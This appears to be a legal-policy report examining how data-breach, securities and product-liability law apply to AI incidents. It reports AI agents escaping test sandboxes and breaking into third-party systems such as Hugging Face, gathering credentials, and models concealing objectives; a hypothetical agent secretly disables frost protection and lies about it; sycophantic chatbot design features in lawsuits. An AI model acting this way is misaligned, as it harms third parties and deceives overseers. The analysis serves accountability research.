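| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | An incident with a significant impact on their own services | 24 hours |
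| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | An attacker exploits a flaw in their product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours |
| CIRCIA (US) | Organisations in critical infrastructure sectors | They experience a substantial cyber incident | 72 hours |

NIS2 requires a fuller notification of a significant incident within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Organisations can report near misses voluntarily. AI development is not a listed sector, though a developer that also sells cloud computing could be covered. Even then, it would only have to report incidents affecting its own services. If its agent attacked another company while those services ran normally, it is not clear that the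 developer would have to report the attack.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. In July, OpenAI's agents took control of an internal tool, and OpenAI reported a flaw in the tool to its maker. If that happened now and the maker sold the tool in the EU, the maker might have 24 hours to warn the authorities. But the Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, and it is unclear whether an agent trying to pass a test is malicious in that sense. The maker could still have to report the event if it was a severe incident affecting the product's security, which does not require a malicious actor.

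CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, requires an organisation that "experiences" an incident to report it to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. The duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The statute excludes near misses, since an incident must actually endanger a system or its data, and good-faith testing requested by the system's owner. The testing exception would not cover a developer whose agent left the practice environment and attacked another organisation, but the developer would have no duty to report anyway, because that duty falls on the organisation attacked.

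These rules rely on the organisation attacked or the maker of a flawed product to report incidents. A developer whose own agent carried out the attack may hold the best evidence but have no duty under these rules to notify anyone.

### Why computer-crime law does not fill the gap

Criminal law applies to attackers, but the main hacking offences require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. EU law requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access.

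An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor has to show that an employee or the company had the intent. The staff who ran OpenAI's security tests intended the agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox. They did not choose Hugging Face as a target or know that the attack was under way. The agents' written reasoning identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks, but no settled rule treats a model's reasoning as the knowledge of the company running it.

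Each warning would strengthen the case against a developer. OpenAI resumed its security tests after discovering that agents had taken over an internal tool, days before they broke into Hugging Face. A prosecutor could argue that a company is reckless if it keeps running such tests without better controls, but recklessness is usually not enough. The US statute makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only where the initial access was intentional. Victims who sue under the same statute must also show that someone violated it.

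These offences punish the break-in but impose no duty to tell the victim, a regulator or other laboratories about it, so even a successful prosecution would not serve the purpose of an incident rule. They may also discourage disclosure, for the same reason that lawsuits do.

### The four incidents under these rules

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to a reportable data breach. Hugging Face controls the data of its customers and employees, including users in the EU, so it had to consider whether the agents' access to search-related metadata and internal messages put anyone at risk. If it did, Hugging Face had to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It could also have had to report the incident under NIS2 if its hosting business counts as cloud computing.

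Because OpenAI was not the controller of Hugging Face's data, it had no GDPR duty to report that its agents had taken the data. If OpenAI unlawfully stored copied personal data, that would be a separate violation rather than a reportable breach. OpenAI could have had its own GDPR duty to report only if the agents had reached personal data on its internal network, which they had also broken into.

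**The German wiki.** There are no reports that the agents obtained personal data from DseWiki, so the GDPR duty probably never arose. A dormant hobby site is also far too small to fall under NIS2. Criminal law is an awkward fit because anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents didn't need to break in to post there. The incident took up tens of hours of a volunteer's evenings, but none of these duties required anyone to report it.

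Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme covers government agencies and most larger organisations. It applies when personal information that an organisation holds is lost, or is accessed or disclosed without authority, and this is likely to cause serious harm to at least one person. An organisation that suspects such a breach has up to 30 days to assess it. If the organisation confirms the breach, it must notify the Australian Information Commissioner and the people affected as soon as practicable.

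On the facts both sides accept, the scheme did not apply, because there is no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records. Even if the agent wrote files to a server, as the government alleges, the scheme would still not apply, because altering a system does not trigger it. The duty to notify would in any case have fallen on the agency holding the information, so OpenAI did not miss a deadline under this scheme by taking 84 days.

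Hall (2026) similarly argues in *Transparency, accountability and data protection* that the incident may well have fallen below the UK reporting threshold because of the kind of data involved and because it was contained. Hall would prefer to give companies less discretion, and points to US health privacy law, which requires notice to the health department and the media within 60 days when a breach affects more than 500 people. A fixed number does make disputes less likely, but it would not have helped here because no patients are known to be affected.

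Anthropic's agents put false information into a government system through visa applications, but there are no reports that they took anyone's data. If they had used a real person's details, that could have been unlawful, but it would not have breached the State Department's security. The agents also reportedly tried to get into other government websites, but failed attempts usually don't trigger notification duties that require a completed intrusion. The US offence of making false statements to the federal government requires someone to act knowingly and wilfully, so it raises the same problem of intent as the hacking laws.

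In none of the four cases did these rules clearly require the developer to tell the people whose systems its agents had used.

### Where the rules work well

Breach rules work much better when an AI system leaks the data of the people it is meant to serve. Suppose a clinic in France uses an AI assistant to write to its patients, and the assistant attaches one patient's test results to a message for another. Authorities already treat a misaddressed letter as a personal data breach, and the assistant's mistake is also one.

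The clinic is the controller, so it must notify the French authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the assistant's developer notices first, it must tell the clinic. Because health data is sensitive, the clinic would probably also have to tell the patient whose results were sent to the wrong person. The duty to report applies even if nobody has established the cause. The clinic would have to report the breach whether the assistant confused two similar names, hit a software bug, or attached every file it could find because that was the quickest way to finish the task, though only the last might be misalignment.

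The clinic's report would probably describe one patient and one document. If the developer found the same fault at fifty clinics, it would have to tell each of them, and the authority could receive fifty separate reports. Only the developer is sure to see that the breaches share a cause, and as a processor it has no duty under the GDPR to tell the authority.

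## Securities disclosure

US securities law requires companies to tell investors about events that could affect the value of their shares, regardless of who else those events harm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces three technology-neutral duties that are relevant to AI incidents. A public company must report a material cybersecurity incident within days, describe its main risks in regular filings, and avoid misleading investors.

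### The four-day rule

Companies use Form 8-K to announce major events between regular reports. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required public companies to disclose any cybersecurity incident they find to be material. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to file. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company's finances, as Merken and Scarcella explain. A company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

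The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The definition includes accidents, so nobody has to decide whether an AI agent was "malicious", as they might under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. But it only covers danger to systems that the company owns or uses. OpenAI's agents endangered the company's own systems when they read its stored secrets, so if OpenAI had been a public company, it would have had to assess whether that event was material. It probably would not have had to do so when the agents copied Hugging Face's code, because that endangered another company's systems.

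Federal guidance from October 2026 makes a similar distinction. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that an AI system is the source of what the guidance calls a control incident, while a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Item 1.05 covers only cybersecurity incidents.

### When an incident is material

The legal test for materiality comes from two Supreme Court cases, neither involving computers. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The court rejected a looser test that counted a fact as material if a shareholder *might* find it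 important, because it feared that companies worried about liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended this test to securities fraud and explained how to apply it to events that may never happen. Basic had publicly denied holding merger talks while they were under way, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, in light of everything else the company does. A merger that would end a small company's independence can therefore be material while it is still fairly unlikely.

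The court gave no formula, but multiplying the two numbers roughly shows how the test works. In the invented example below, Colossus is one of the world's largest technology companies, and Minnow sells booking software to clinics.

| | Colossus | Minnow |
|---|---|---|
| The event | An agent under test takes over internal servers and uses them to break into a hospital | An agent tidying a database deletes one customer's bookings |
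| Annual profit | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Estimated chance of a serious loss | 10% | 40% |
| Size of that loss | $500 million in fines and damages | $4 million a year, if the customer leaves |
| Probability × magnitude | $50 million | $1.6 million |
| Share of annual profit | 0.05% | 16% |
| Likely finding | Immaterial | Material |

A reasonable investor in Colossus could ignore the hospital break-in, although most people would find it far more alarming than Minnow's incident. Minnow would have to file within four business days of determining that its incident was material.

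Whether the incident is material for Colossus depends on why the agent did it. If engineers find that the behaviour is likely to recur in a product that earns $40 billion a year, and estimate a 25% chance that regulators will suspend the product, the expected loss is $10 billion. That is 10% of profit, so the incident is probably material. A company that never investigates the cause may never reach that finding, although an unreasonable delay would itself break the rule. SEC staff guidance warns against relying on percentages alone, so Colossus would have to consider its reputation and customer relations as well.

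The EU has no equivalent of Item 1.05, but its Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish inside information that directly concerns them as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the share price significantly if published. A company can delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if it keeps the information confidential and meets a further condition meant to avoid misleading the public. The duty covers companies that have sought an EU listing. For a very large company, it would exclude much the same incidents as the US test.

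### What companies file

Filings under the US rule are few and mostly vague. The law firm Paul Hastings counted about 75 disclosures by 48 companies from the rule's start to late 2024, including some made voluntarily under another item. Fewer than one in ten described a material impact.

Many early filers reported incidents they had not found to be material. In January 2024 Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report that Russian state hackers had read senior executives' email, and added that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. That May the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to put such reports under Item 8.01, which is voluntary, and to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material. Companies usually file nothing when they find an incident immaterial, so nobody can count how often they reach that finding.

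Banking associations have asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies, according to the SEC's *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* page. They argue that early publicity can help attackers and confuse investors. A good example for their case came in November 2023, when a ransomware gang reported one of its own victims to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

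The petition had not ended the duty by September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described it as current law. In April, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), from a group of financial trade associations, also treated the duty as in force while recommending changes to cyber disclosure. The SEC's recent proposals on other rules would reduce what companies must disclose. On 29 May, for example, the SEC (2026) proposed to drop its climate disclosure rules and called for disclosure "guided by materiality as the North Star". Item 1.05 already applies only to material incidents, so that principle alone doesn't determine whether the SEC will keep it.

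### Risk factors and misleading statements

An incident that does not require an 8-K can still affect what a company must put in its regular reports. Public companies describe their main risks each year and update those descriptions quarterly if the risks change materially. On 5 May the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file interim reports every six months instead of every three. If the SEC adopts the change, investors could wait longer to read about an AI incident that fell outside Item 1.05.

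Securities law doesn't generally require a company to disclose bad news just because investors would want to know it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors suing over an omission under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule must point to a statement that the omission made misleading.

A risk factor can be a misleading statement if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies for playing down their exposure to the SolarWinds hack. Unisys paid the most, $4 million, because it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. A developer that warned investors its models "could" escape a test, knowing that they already had, would risk a similar penalty if the escape was material. The SEC would not have to show that anyone outside the company was harmed, so this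 is one of the few older rules that can apply to an AI's behaviour alone.

Most completed enforcement actions over AI have concerned exaggerated claims about its abilities. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. A case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, came closer to addressing safety. In November 2024 the FTC settled with Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools, over claims about what the scanners could detect. Those cases depended on whether a product worked as advertised. Proving that a developer lied about its model's alignment would be harder, because experts disagree about how to measure alignment and the developer holds most of the evidence.

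According to Merken and Scarcella, the FTC's powers could still cover a company that conceals known dangers in its AI or makes inaccurate claims about safeguards. In October 2026 the agency sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection and product safety. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reported the demand from Anthropic's own filing. The demand shows that the agency is interested but doesn't mean it has found a violation.

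### Alphabet and the Gemini intrusions

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a real counterpart to Colossus. In September 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Alphabet's shares did not move in response, according to *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026). They fell in late October, when revenue and profit both missed expectations, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026).

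It is unclear whether Alphabet mentioned the intrusions in any SEC filing. It probably had no duty to do so under Item 1.05, because the agents endangered other companies' systems and even a costly outcome would have been tiny relative to Alphabet's finances. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of future commitments. A $50 million settlement with the three victims would equal less than 0.005% of that sum.

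Some federal courts treat a flat share price as strong evidence that news was immaterial. It is weaker evidence here because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar break-ins, and investors may have assumed that Google had the same problem. If a public company had been the first to disclose such a break-in, its share price might have moved more.

In 2024 Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit over its failure to disclose a software bug for $350 million. Google had found in 2018 that the bug, in its social network Google+, had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers. It fixed the bug and told nobody, and Alphabet said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that they had a plausible case. Although the bug had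 caused no known misuse of data, the shareholders argued that Alphabet had hidden a problem likely to damage trust in its business. Shareholders could make the same argument about an undisclosed pattern of misaligned behaviour.

### Anthropic's filing to go public

A company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, before it sells shares to the public. If the S-1 contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. This gives the company a strong reason to disclose anything it might later be accused of omitting.

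The risk factors section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026) has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Anthropic disclosed actual incidents as well as possible ones. Almazora reports that four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one session, an early version of a model could not complete its task. It found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system, gathered more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic told investors that it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It also reported suspending some security tests and pausing higher-risk training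 environments.

These failures, which Almazora calls previously undisclosed, may be the same break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and September, since both were caused by an internet connection left open by mistake. If so, investors got new details about incidents already disclosed.

The risk factors also cover misalignment in the models Anthropic uses internally, which do a growing share of its coding and safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in this work could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

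Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a lot of repetitive boilerplate and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger by treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both can be right, because a long list of everything that might go wrong protects a company from lawsuits but doesn't show which risks the company takes most seriously. The account of the four break-ins is more useful, since outsiders can compare it with what Anthropic published earlier.

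### Investors and everyone else

The main advantage of securities law is that it already has an experienced regulator, large penalties and private plaintiffs with a financial reason to investigate. It does not depend on a definition of AI, and its rules on false statements apply even to claims about unreleased models. Securities filings are addressed to investors but can also reach the public.

Securities law did little in the four incidents of 2026 because no public company was at the centre of any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in early September (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026), and Hugging Face is also private. The anti-fraud rules cover private share sales, and the SEC used them in 2018 against Theranos, a private blood-testing company. But private companies don't file 8-Ks or quarterly reports, so there are far fewer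 statements to check.

OpenAI or Anthropic would come under Item 1.05 if it went public, but that would have made little difference in the German wiki, Medicare portal or visa form cases, because the agents acted on somebody else's website. The evenings the wiki moderator lost would not matter to a reasonable investor in OpenAI, and no securities rule would have required the company to tell the moderator whose agents were responsible.

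Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This duty governs how they run the company but doesn't expand what securities law requires them to disclose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

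## Product liability

Product liability law compensates people hurt by defective products, including bystanders. It imposes no duty to report, so outsiders learn from it only through the documents, testimony and rulings that lawsuits make public. Separate safety laws do require manufacturers to report dangerous goods to regulators, but it is doubtful that those duties cover software sold on its own.

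### Defect, causation and strict liability

Suppose the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water burns the owner. To win under strict liability, the owner must prove that the kettle was defective, that the owner suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer has to pay even if it carefully inspected every kettle. To win in negligence, the owner must also show that the manufacturer was careless, for example by skipping a test that a reasonable manufacturer would have run.

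American courts recognise three kinds of product defect: a manufacturing flaw in a particular item, an unsafe design, and an inadequate warning. Users of an AI model generally share the same software, so lawsuits over AI mostly concern design and warnings. Courts use two main tests for design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary customer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and the claimant usually has to identify a feasible safer design.

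Under the risk-utility test, a safer design for an AI product can be a safeguard around the model, such as an age check or a rule that ends dangerous conversations. A claimant may therefore not need to point to the line of code that should have been different, which would be hard to do. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a generative AI system makes the choices it does.

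### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's strict liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market, or put into service there, from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market or put into service before that date stay under the 1985 rules.

The new directive lists software as a product, which the old one did not. It exempts only free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. According to its preamble, AI developers count as manufacturers, but information is not a product. The EU's highest court drew a similar line in 2021, when it held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction.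 If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the harm came from information, and the injured user could answer that it came from unsafe software. The directive does not clearly settle who would be right.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
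- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Claimants can also recover financial losses that result from such damage, like wages lost after an injury. They can't recover pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any such damage. The preamble also excludes privacy violations and discrimination where they are the only harm. National law may still compensate people for these on other grounds.

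A hypothetical example shows the limits of product liability. In 2027 a family buys an AI agent to manage its heating and asks it to cut the gas bill. The agent finds that the boiler's frost protection burns gas at night, switches the protection off, and tells the family it is still on.

| What happens next | Can the family claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The pipes freeze, burst and flood the home | Yes, if the agent was defective |
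| The flood destroys a computer holding the only copies of the family's photos | Yes, for the computer and the photos |
| The agent also changes gas supplier, which costs the family a €900 exit fee | Not for the fee, which is pure economic loss |
| The pipes burst in a separate office that the family uses only for work | No, because the property is exclusively professional |
| The night is mild and nothing freezes | No, because there is no damage |

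The family can sue the company that sold the agent. If the defect is in an AI model that another company supplied as a component, the family can sue that company too. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude liability. The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

### How a claimant can prove a defect

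The family saw only the flood, and the companies hold the evidence of what the agent did and why. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, a claimant who has shown that a claim is plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when an agent's activity log runs to thousands of pages. But the duty covers only evidence that the company has, and a developer may have no logs to disclose unless another law requires it to keep them.

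Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it. The court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after the claimant has seen the company's evidence, the court must presume one or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

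A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could become an important defence for AI developers, because their tests do not reliably detect misalignment. The defence would be weaker if the company had already published evidence of similar behaviour in its own models. A manufacturer is also not normally liable for defects that arose only after the product's release. This exemption does not cover defects caused by software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls, and most developers of online AI models still control their software after release.

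### Unfinished national laws

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that most were behind schedule.

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
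| First steps only | 7, including France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

Several of the countries with drafts expected to adopt them in the autumn, so the count has probably risen. The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a private company. If Spain missed the deadline, a Spanish court would have to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not apply Article 10 directly to an AI developer.

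National rules will also differ somewhat. Finland will not let companies argue that a defect was undiscoverable, an exclusion the directive allows. Finland and Sweden have drafted easier tests for the presumptions in complex cases, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this. A family whose heating agent malfunctioned might therefore win its case more easily in Finland than in Germany.

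### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people who sue for negligence, including for losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's harmful output.

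In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's legislators. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies. The deadlock was real, but the Commission was also trying to reduce regulation at the time, so the deadlock may not have been the only reason.

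The incidents of 2026 revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit. Uuk says that several members of the European Parliament, including Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when AI companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

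Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would only partly fill those gaps. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, which are defined by uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A model in a hacking test would probably not qualify. For other systems, courts would have presumed causation only if they found it excessively difficult to prove. A business whose servers an agent had attacked would still have needed to show that the developer was at fault, with no new right to see the developer's records.

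### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been using the company's app, Character.AI, in which people talk with chatbots that play characters. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to build the app. Her claims included strict liability for an unsafe design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

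The defendants argued that the app was a service, to which strict liability does not apply, and that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The ruling had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it did not establish that the app was defective.

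Conway's distinction could be hard to apply in a misalignment case. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but if a chatbot manipulates someone through its words alone, in a way its developer never intended, the claimant has to connect those words to some feature of the design.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the parties had agreed to settle and that the court had dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies settled several similar lawsuits at the same time. According to Fortune (2026), they did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The settlements may well have served the families, but they meant that no trial examined why the chatbots behaved as they did.

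### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their claims include strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they rely partly on the consumer expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. As evidence of a safer alternative, they allege that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove this allegation, they won't need to explain why the model produced any particular sentence.

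OpenAI denies liability. It has argued in court that Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

In February 2026 a California court combined Raine and other lawsuits into a single proceeding of twelve cases. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, which comes from lawyers for some of the families. The claimants allege that the model's "sycophantic design", its tendency to agree with and flatter users, reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. In October the same organisation helped to file four more cases, which it expected to join the proceeding.

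OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service". If a court accepts that description, it would defeat the strict liability claims but probably not the whole case, although National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it would decide the case. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge held that social media platforms were not products but still let users' negligence claims proceed. If the San Francisco court did the same, the families could continue, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

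A federal court may answer the question separately. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a judge refused to pause Lyons v. OpenAI while the state cases continued. Lyons is a strict liability case over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Congress could also settle the question through the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

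Claimants in the California cases are likely to demand OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and the records of its pre-release attempts to make its models misbehave. A data-breach notice or a securities filing would contain very little of this information. But a court can keep such documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before anyone presents them at trial.

State attorneys general opened another route to liability on 14 October, when they filed eight lawsuits against OpenAI, described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also cite its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. That count is an early test of whether a state can hold a developer responsible for an agent that no customer was using.

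### Duties to report dangerous products

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report dangerous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), whether or not anyone has sued. They must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure whether its information meets this standard can normally spend up to ten working days investigating.

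The duty to report can cover near misses, because it doesn't require that anyone was hurt. The CPSC can also consider a product defective even if it works exactly as designed. Suppose a toy robot that runs on an AI model talks a child into unlocking a medicine cabinet during a demonstration, and a parent steps in. The manufacturer may still have to report the event, but it would not have to concede that the toy was defective.

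In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, partly because it had not promptly reported that people could be pulled under its treadmill. But the CPSC usually has to keep such reports confidential, so another toy company using the same AI model might not learn of a failure unless there was a recall.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation imposes a narrower duty. Under Article 20, a manufacturer that learns of an accident involving its product must notify the authorities in the country concerned without undue delay if someone has died or suffered serious effects on their health or safety. The preamble mentions depression and other psychological risks of new technology. Article 9 separately requires manufacturers to inform the authorities immediately if they have reason to believe that a product they have sold is dangerous, even if there has been no accident.

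Both laws cover software inside a physical product, such as the toy robot. Whether they cover stand-alone software is much less certain. The American law covers an "article" for use in homes, schools or recreation, and the European one covers an "item" that consumers are likely to use. Neither definition mentions software, whereas the new Product Liability Directive does. From 9 December, an EU developer could therefore owe compensation for a dangerous chatbot even if it was unclear whether the safety regulation required the developer to report it.

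Section 37 of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to report to the CPSC when three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in settlements or judgments for the claimants within a fixed two-year period. If a chatbot counted as a consumer product, the Character.AI settlements might have met that test.

### Is an unintended strategy a defect?

The heating agent worked out how to save gas, carried out its plan and hid what it had done. Nothing broke down, so an incident category that depended on mechanical failure would miss this case. But the EU's test of defect is whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a family is entitled to expect that its heating system will not secretly disable frost protection. The developer's intentions are irrelevant, and the preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a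 product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

Strict liability avoids the dispute over causes that makes "misalignment" difficult to use as a trigger. In the GPT-4o cases, critics allege that OpenAI trained the model to please users because that kept them talking, but the flattery may instead have been an unwanted side effect of training. Only a side effect would be misalignment. A jury deciding whether the model was less safe than customers expect would not have to determine which explanation is right.

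Developers could respond by lowering users' expectations. The directive lets courts consider a product's labelling and instructions, and most chatbots already carry a notice that they make mistakes. Such a notice might defeat a claim over a factual error, such as a wrong boiling point, but it gives users little warning that an agent might conceal its actions. The legal standard is also what people are *entitled* to expect, so a developer should not be able to escape liability just because the public has grown used to misbehaving agents.

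Proof is harder when an agent harms a stranger. The family knows which company sold it the heating agent, but the moderator of the German wiki did not know whose agents were flooding the site. Without a defendant, a court cannot order anyone to disclose evidence. The three-year limit would not start until the moderator knew, or should have known, who was responsible.

Product liability law largely does not cover models that a developer has never released. A company is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A developer that used an unreleased model for its daily work in Paris might therefore be liable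 for damage the model caused. It is less clear whether a safety test would count as commercial use, and a test outside the EU would not count as putting the model into service. American strict product liability likewise applies to those who sell or distribute products.

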